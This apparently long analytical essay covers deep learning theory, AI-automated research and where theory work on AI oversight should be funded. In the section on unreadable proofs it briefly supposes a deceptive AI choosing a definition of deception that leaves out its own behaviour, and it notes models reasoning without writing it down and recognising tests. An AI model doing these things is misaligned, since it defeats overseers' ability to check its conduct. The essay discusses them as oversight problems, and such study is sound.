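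### Speeding up AI

A better theory of training would help people build dangerous models as well as safe ones. Scaling laws have already helped developers make models more capable. In 2022 Hoffmann and collaborators used scaling laws to conclude that developers were making models too large for their data. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which took about as much computing power to train as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had a quarter of the parameters. Chinchilla did better on most tests and needed less computing power to run. With μP, Yang and collaborators tuned a model of 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one of 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much computing power as pretraining, and the large model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size.

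Scaling laws also have a clear use in safety, which is to check planned models against an agreed limit on loss. μP helps less directly, by making small models better stand-ins for large ones in experiments. In both cases, the capability gains came sooner than the safety gains and are easier to demonstrate. Kaplan argues that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) without human oversight, because they are so unsure about alignment. A better theory of training would also make recursive self-improvement easier.

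Companies may have found these gains anyway, because they have strong reasons to look for them. The gains are also limited. A result that doubled training efficiency would have the same effect as doubling the compute, which would remove about 12% of the reducible loss according to the 2024 refit of the scaling law. Repeated doublings would add up, but a single theorem is unlikely to transform AI.

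Theorists can also choose their questions. Simon and colleagues list ten open directions. Work on optimisers and hyperparameters would mostly make training cheaper, while work on how to define features would mostly help with oversight, though a good definition might also help engineers design better networks.

Under Pachocki's proposal, progress past each limit would depend on progress in oversight, so the choice of theoretical questions would matter more. Theory that improved oversight would help companies move past a limit safely, while theory that only improved training would bring them to it sooner. No such limit exists now, and Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki does not say where the first should be. Meanwhile, companies can immediately use any result that makes training cheaper. This is a good reason to prefer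 some theoretical questions to others, but not to give up on theory.

### Whether AI will find the theory first

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. According to Huxiu, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks AI research demands far less raw intelligence than that proof, so models are already clever enough to automate it. Pachocki writes that a rapid series of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Simon and colleagues hope to settle their ten questions within a decade, which would be too late to guide those advances.

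AI already does part of the research work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to Huxiu. Some of the company's researchers credit discussions with Codex, its coding agent, for key insights in the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company counted 3.1 workdays by agents for every human workday.

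*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. On eight AI research tasks, each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one GPU. The team recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best expert on each task. A model that reached that expert's score in 20 hours instead of 40 would have a compute multiplier of 2.

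The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025. Their final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, so the models' speed at reaching good results has grown much faster than their ability to improve on those results.

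Other findings in the study matter more for theory. None of the 540 submissions by models contained a component absent from the existing literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not have called for invention. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed, a habit that could lead a theorist to try to explain differences that were due to chance.

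The study did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, which included planning research projects, and the two leading models averaged 65%. Epoch's work is not deep learning theory, but theorists need the same kinds of judgement.

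The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence of mathematical ability but weaker evidence of this judgement, because the problem was stated exactly and software could check the proof. Several open questions about deep learning are about finding the right definition of a feature, of simplicity or of similarity between models, and software can't check whether a definition is useful. Laws about learning rates or loss are easier to test with quick experiments, which is where TasteVal found models strongest. AI is therefore likely to advance the theory that makes training cheaper before the theory most needed for oversight.

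It is also unclear how much AI has sped up AI research so far. The ability scores of Anthropic's models have risen faster since late 2025, which many people attribute to coding agents. nostalgebraist replies that the scores of OpenAI's models sped up similarly in 2024, before agents were good enough to help much, and suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning explains both.

Simon and colleagues think that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits that description, though it does not show how long people will still be needed. They also reply that theory is already useful. This is true of μP, but it does not help someone starting a ten-year project now. Their best reply is that human oversight of AI requires a theory that people can understand.

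### Proofs that nobody can read

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at five seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about eight years. People still know that the theorem is true, because the checker verified the proof and the statement is short enough for mathematicians to read. The day after the announcement, the groups behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the statement was the right one and that the proof was correct.

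Overseers could use an unreadable proof about a neural network in the same way, provided they could read the theorem. Suppose an AI proved that a certain training procedure produces models that deceive users in at most one conversation in a billion. A regulator could accept the proof without following it, but would have to decide whether the theorem's definition of deception covered the cases that matter. Someone would also have to check that the real training data met the theorem's assumptions. A proof checker can do neither, and a deceptive AI could choose a definition that left out its own behaviour.

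An AI could also make forecasts without a theory. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. A naive guess is that each score will equal the previous one, and random variation limits how accurate any forecast can be. The best models have closed half the gap between the naive guess and that limit. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. A good enough forecaster could warn a developer about a training run before it began.

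People could test such a forecaster against past results without understanding how it worked. They would have less reason to trust it on a new kind of model, where a warning might matter most, because they would not know which conditions its accuracy depended on. With a law they could read, they could at least check whether its assumptions still held. The forecaster would be even harder to trust if it were predicting the behaviour of its own successor. Reading its reasoning might not be enough to resolve the doubt, because OpenAI has found that as models' loss falls, they can do more complex reasoning without writing it down.

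## The argument that universities should do this work

If human oversight of AI requires a theory that people can understand, someone has to pay people to look for it. The physicist Surya Ganguli argues that they should work at universities. In 2025 the Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science, put him in charge of a new research collaboration on the physics of learning, and Stanford HAI's *Three Reasons Why Universities are Crucial for Understanding AI* (2025) sets out his case. HAI is Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Its directors, John Etchemendy, James Landay and Fei-Fei Li, made a broader argument about eight weeks later with their colleague Christopher Manning, in Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025). Between them, the two articles suggest an argument with five premises:

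1. Companies pursue performance and put too little into explaining it.
2. Companies keep much of what they learn secret.
3. The work needs physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists.
4. Universities can afford to do it.
5. People who oversee AI need evidence from researchers who are independent of the companies.

Ganguli states the first three himself. His conclusion also assumes that universities can afford the work. The HAI directors doubt that universities can, unless they get more computing power and organise research differently.

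### What companies study

Ganguli argues that leading AI companies concentrate on performance without necessarily understanding how their systems achieve it. But company researchers have done much of the work that explains deep learning. Most of the researchers who ran the random-label experiment worked at Google, and Greg Yang did most of his work on μP at Microsoft. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the best-known scaling laws, and a team at Anthropic showed how small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. The exact solutions for linear networks, the theory of lazy training, the edge of stability and the token-level bounds came mainly from universities and public institutes.

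The companies lead the universities in citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 969 papers on generative AI from Google DeepMind, which had 69,453 citations, more than those of the top four universities in the comparison combined. Anthropic and OpenAI had only 62 and 64 papers, after adjustment for shared authorship, but these were also widely cited. However, citations measure attention, and papers about famous models attract a lot of attention.

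Most AI companies publish far less. The Chinese news report *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study in which John Ioannidis of Stanford and his team examined 317 AI start-ups that had each reached a value of over $1 billion. They found that more than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of the citations, but only 8 of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The study leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where companies now announce many of their results, as well as Google, Microsoft and Meta, because they are not start-ups.

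A better argument for the first premise comes from economics. Suppose a theoretical result would cost $150 million to find and would save each of five companies $100 million. The result would be worth $500 million to the industry, but no company would fund the work alone, because it would save only $100 million whether it published the result or kept it secret. Drug companies can patent what they publish, but according to Nur Ahmed, a researcher at the University of Arkansas whom 许 quotes, AI companies usually gain little from disclosure. Google published the transformer in 2017 and patented parts of it, yet nobody pays Google to use it.

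The strength of this argument depends on how soon a discovery becomes useful. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* points out that basic and applied research overlap in AI. The transformer, for example, was basic research that Google's engineers put to use almost at once. Companies therefore have good reasons to fund some basic science, especially if it makes training cheaper. They have less reason to look for the right definition of a feature, or for a result that would mainly help a regulator, although some companies do fund such research, as Anthropic's work on interpretability shows.

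### What companies disclose

The premise about secrecy has stronger support. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The Stanford HAI directors add that DeepMind has introduced six-month embargoes and stricter internal review of papers, and that Meta has drastically cut its fundamental research unit.

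The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily released in late 2026 are an exception. But a theorist who wants to test a scaling law needs the number of parameters and training tokens for each loss, and OpenAI's chart gives only dates. Both companies published during a dispute over how to regulate AI, and the figures helped each argue its side. A researcher cannot plan a project around disclosures that depend on a company's interests at the time.

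Universities cannot make up for this just by publishing their own work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, says that whether results appear in a journal or on a blog matters less than whether outsiders get enough code, data or weights to check them. By this standard, a company that releases a model's weights can do more for science than a professor who publishes a theorem about a model nobody can inspect.

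Publishing everything also has risks. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns that AI research can speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems, whether or not researchers publish it. A published method for cheaper training reaches careless developers as well as careful ones. The case for openness is therefore stronger for work on oversight, where the public gains if every developer adopts a result, than for work on efficiency.

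### Physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists

Physicists have long studied materials in which billions of particles interact and produce behaviour that no single particle has. Ganguli thinks their methods suit networks with billions of weights. His collaboration has 17 principal investigators at 12 universities, who want to know how training data, architecture and the course of training combine to produce abilities such as reasoning. One of them, Eva Silverstein, who helped develop the energy-conserving optimiser, hopes the work will also lead to smaller networks. Engineers can sometimes prune unnecessary connections after training, but they would need to understand a network well to know before training which ones it could do without.

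Collaborations of this type receive up to $2 million a year for four years, and the Simons Foundation may extend them for three more. Split equally among the investigators, $2 million a year is about $118,000 each, including overheads, which is perhaps enough to employ one junior researcher.

The collaboration has already produced useful results on this budget. The Simons Foundation's *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation* lists the talks at the collaboration's annual meeting in September. Matthieu Wyart presented the theory that predicts the data exponent of scaling laws from the statistics of text. He also described artificial languages with a hidden hierarchy, which networks can learn with much less data if they predict abstract representations instead of the next token. Michael Douglas reported on mathematics models with fully open data and checkpoints,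 which let researchers measure how success on a problem depends on its distance from the training set. His group's theory of reasoning in simplified attention models identifies conditions under which longer reasoning helps, stops helping or does harm. Cengiz Pehlevan spoke about improvements in training that companies have adopted.

An older programme has produced more mathematics. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Simons Foundation set up two teams to study the foundations of deep learning, and NSF announced $10 million for each over five years. According to the Simons Foundation's *2025 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting*, René Vidal showed that in certain two-layer networks, the neurons first line up with the classes in the data, and only then does the loss fall. Small, deliberate changes to the input could fool the trained networks,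 but he found that a different nonlinearity prevented this without reducing accuracy.

These results support the claim that physicists and mathematicians can contribute a lot, but they don't show that those researchers have to work at universities. Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins before he became Anthropic's chief science officer. The foundation had announced Yasaman Bahri as a member from the University of Maryland, but the programme for the September meeting lists her under Google. Universities do have the advantage of employing experts in many subjects that a company would have little reason to hire for. The Alignment Project, the UK-led fund that supports Silverstein and Ganguli's work on optimisers, also supports the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They study what an AI system should remember or deliberately forget, and how the rules and incentives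 around it could make it safer.

### The compute divide

Academics once built most large models. Among the 650 notable models examined in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), academic laboratories produced about 65% of those in the top quarter for computing power in the early 2010s, and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2024 companies produced nearly 90% of notable models and academics produced none, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). A typical academic AI researcher in a 2024 survey could use about four GPUs (the chips that train most networks) at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

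The difference in hardware is enormous, but the difference in the models it can train is smaller. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter, that is 120N². If each GPU does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, then 30 days of training allows:

| GPUs | Example | Parameters | Training tokens |
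|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A typical academic | 6 billion | 120 billion |
| 384 | Harvard's purchase in 2023 | 58 billion | 1.2 trillion |
| 350,000 | Meta's purchase in 2024 | 1.7 trillion | 35 trillion |

The purchase figures come from Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). Meta's order was 87,500 times the size of the typical academic's share, but it could train a model only about 300 times as large, because the number of operations grows with the square of N. These figures assume ideal conditions. In practice, many academics have slower chips, large clusters lose some efficiency, and no university gives one team all its GPUs for a month.

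Scientists also need more than one run. To compare 100 settings in the same month, the typical academic would have to use models of about 600 million parameters. Such models are large enough for many experiments on learning rates, grokking or features, and larger than the transformers in most theoretical work on these subjects. But the gap between academia and industry continues to grow. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is quadrupling each year.

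More hardware does not guarantee better research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs, though more strongly with the hardware's total speed. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that language processing papers with industry involvement tended to report more computing capacity. Among papers that gave a number of GPUs, the share using only one or two fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025, but only 11.7% used nine or more in 2025.

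Public institutions can train large models if a government pays. The larger Apertus model, from the Swiss institutes, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train (6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens), which would take four H100s about 125 years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models reportedly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, or less than about 16 times as many. Comparing single training runs understates the gap between the Swiss institutes and Anthropic, because companies also spend heavily on experiments, data and reinforcement learning.

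### What small and open models allow

Researchers who cannot train a large model can often study someone else's. Google's release of BERT in 2018 gave academics a model that many of them could not have afforded to train. Besiroglu and colleagues found that by 2021, 65 papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, studied or used BERT-family models, up from 20 in 2019. But they point out that a company can influence what academics study by choosing which models to release.

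Researchers can study some questions about large models without using one. OpenAI used GPT-4 and a much weaker supervisor to show that a strong model can outperform the model that teaches it. Nati Srebro and collaborators reproduced the effect in two-layer networks whose first layer stays random. They trained a teacher with few random features on a task, then trained a student with many random features only on the teacher's answers. The student outperformed the teacher if its training stopped early enough. Because the setting is so simple, they could also prove how large the improvement can be.

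Research on emergent misalignment also moved from closed to open models. A team of outsiders discovered the effect by paying to fine-tune GPT-4o. Others then found it in open models small enough for a single researcher to alter the activations throughout training. The effect was much weaker in some small models, so anyone who had studied only those might have missed it.

Other phenomena are out of reach for outsiders:

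- Users could count goblins in ChatGPT's answers, but only OpenAI could examine the reward that had caused them.
- OpenAI saw new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity as its models' loss fell below 0.8, and no university has a comparable series of models.
- Recent models have become better at recognising tests, which researchers can study in open models but can measure in the most capable unreleased ones only with a company's permission.
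- The token-level bound based on training curves starts to improve on simpler bounds only at an estimated 20 to 30 billion parameters, which is too large for most academics to train from scratch.

Universities are therefore well placed to propose theories and test them on small models, but less able to check whether those theories hold for the systems that people most want to oversee. A law that works across a thousandfold range of sizes may be good evidence about a model ten times larger than the largest one tested, but a theorist still needs someone with a large model to test it.

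### Independence

Governments will rely on theory only if they trust the people who apply it. A company has an interest in concluding that its own model is safe. Outside evaluators are meant to correct for this, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators can publish, because they worry about revealing trade secrets. Anthropic had such control over METR's October review of its risk report, and readers have to trust that neither side let this affect the conclusions.

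A professor with tenure and public funding has more freedom, at least when studying an open model. But a professor who needs access to a closed model would probably face the same terms as other evaluators. University researchers also take money from companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services contributed too. Brookings discloses that Microsoft and IBM give grants to the MIT project whose members documented industry's growing influence on AI research. None of this proves bias, and each donor to a pooled fund has less influence than it would through a direct grant.

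Public funding brings political pressure instead. An executive order of September 2026 directed US agencies to use the term "super intelligence", and NSF's *Super Intelligence* now uses it for research the agency has supported since the early 1960s. The change of vocabulary does little harm, but it shows that the agency takes instructions from an administration with its own plans for AI.

Independent researchers would also need to do work that overseers can use, and so far few do. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 papers on AI safety that appeared at conferences between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability was the largest category, with 761 papers, while only 28 dealt with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. About 0.8% of the papers drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited one. The sample includes papers from companies, so universities are not the only ones neglecting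 this work. Still, giving academics more money for the research they already do might not change that.

### Academic incentives

Universities have their own reasons to study the wrong things. Authors know that conference reviewers tend to respect difficult mathematics. In 2018, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained about theorems that make a paper look deeper without supporting its main claim. Their examples included one of Steinhardt's own papers and the 2014 paper that introduced the optimiser Adam. The Adam paper proved convergence for convex losses, but engineers wanted the method for neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Adam had worked well in the meantime, so the theorem had contributed little to its success.

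Critics in *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that academics choose problems they can finish and publish, and avoid the long, uncertain work that AI safety most needs. One commenter observes that much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability has come from Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. Defenders reply that academics developed SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's individual predictions, and that students get better supervision at universities than on their own. They also think the demand for concrete results keeps a young field from becoming vague and speculative. Both sides eventually agree that the best place for a project depends on the project and the people, which is sensible but gives a funder little guidance.

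Peer review can take months or years, while companies release new models every few months. Preprints, which researchers post online before review, used to solve most of this problem, but now there are too many of them. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the field's main preprint server, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026, and its moderators blamed AI for part of the increase. In October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, but submissions still rose that month. The increase may hurt theorists more than most researchers, because a reader can run published code in an afternoon but may need weeks to find an error in a long proof.

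Allen and Taufer write that universities often judge professors by the grants they win, which gives professors a reason to study what agencies want to fund and to spend much of their time on applications. Teams with administrative support can apply more often, and their success then pays for more support. In a single year, research spending by the best-funded tenth of US computing departments rose from at least $28.5 million to at least $45.5 million, while spending at the lower end barely changed.

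Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004, according to Brookings. Stanford HAI put the average salary of a US computer science professor at $113,000 in 2024 and total pay for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta at $335,000. These departures hurt long research programmes, but society still benefits from the training. If universities produce people who understand deep learning well, some of them will apply that understanding where the largest models are. This benefit depends on universities keeping enough good teachers.

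### Public money in 2026

US support for AI research is growing in some areas, but more of the new money goes to using AI in science than to studying AI itself. In July the government pledged $5 billion for AI in federally backed research, while overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A mathematician who studies why a language model generalises would have a harder time qualifying for such a programme than a biologist who uses the model to design proteins.

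NSF, the main public funder of this kind of theory, says it invests more than $700 million a year in AI, including applications and training. But across all fields, it made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal year 2025, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that NSF withheld $1.4 billion of research money over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that NSF's six traditional research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%, between fiscal years 2024 and 2026. All six, including the directorates for computing and for the mathematical and physical sciences, were cut by more than the 5% limit set by Congress.

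Future NSF funding depends on Congress. The House has backed a further 20% cut and the Senate a modest increase, and lawmakers face a deadline of 11 December, according to McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. Theory is cheap compared with most AI research, but it depends on people, and a group that cannot promise its students several years of funding will struggle to keep them.

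Access to computing power has improved slightly. About 900 research and teaching teams used the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power, in its first two and a half years. In September NSF awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. It has also started a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs, beginning with ten, as Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*. If the ten hubs split the money equally and spent it all on $30,000 GPUs, each could buy about 330, slightly fewer than Harvard bought in 2023. But Allen and Taufer warn that NSF's award for ACCESS, an older shared computing system, ends in 2027.

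Britain has paid more directly for research on alignment. The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with about £15 million and grew to £27 million as more donors joined. It received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, short-listed 101 and chose 60, so at most 7.5% succeeded. The average award would be about £450,000, and some projects also received computing power. The UK AI Security Institute, which leads the project, first said it would open applications for another round in the summer of 2026. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The number of applications suggests that far more people would work on these problems if someone paid them, but it is hard for researchers to build a career on a single round of grants.

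### Facilities, non-profits and access

Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, compares AI to astronomy and proposes an "AI telescope", a shared computing centre where academics could build and study the most powerful models, much as physicists share the particle accelerators at CERN. He thinks clusters that cost $10 million to $100 million are at least 100 times too small. His facility would probably cost over $100 billion, at least ten times as much as the James Webb Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider.

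This would solve the problem of scale, and an international centre could also set common safety standards. But it would take years to agree on and build, during which companies would move ahead, and Baldi acknowledges that it would compete with them directly. It would also be one more developer of extremely capable models, with thousands of academics using them, so it would need strict security and outside oversight. It is also unclear whether theory needs such a centre. Seven years of the Simons collaboration would cost at most $14 million, about one seven-thousandth of the price, and most of the open questions about features, implicit bias or simplicity depend more on new ideas than on having the largest model.

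Non-profit organisations can move faster than universities and have fewer teaching duties. A team centred on a small non-profit, Truthful AI, identified emergent misalignment, and the Alignment Research Center developed early methods for estimating rare outputs. But such groups depend on a few donors and rarely train students or keep a research programme going for decades. Company grants are quicker to arrange and sometimes include access to models, but are least suitable for research whose results might embarrass the company.

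The UK's government institute says it has over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. It also funds academics, and could pass some of that access on to them. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend structured access, under which approved outsiders can run certain experiments on a company's model without receiving its weights. A theorist could then submit a prediction about a large model, have the company or an institute test it, and publish the result whether or not it supported the theory. This would cost far less than a new facility. The company would have to agree in advance which details it may withhold, and give up any say over the conclusions.
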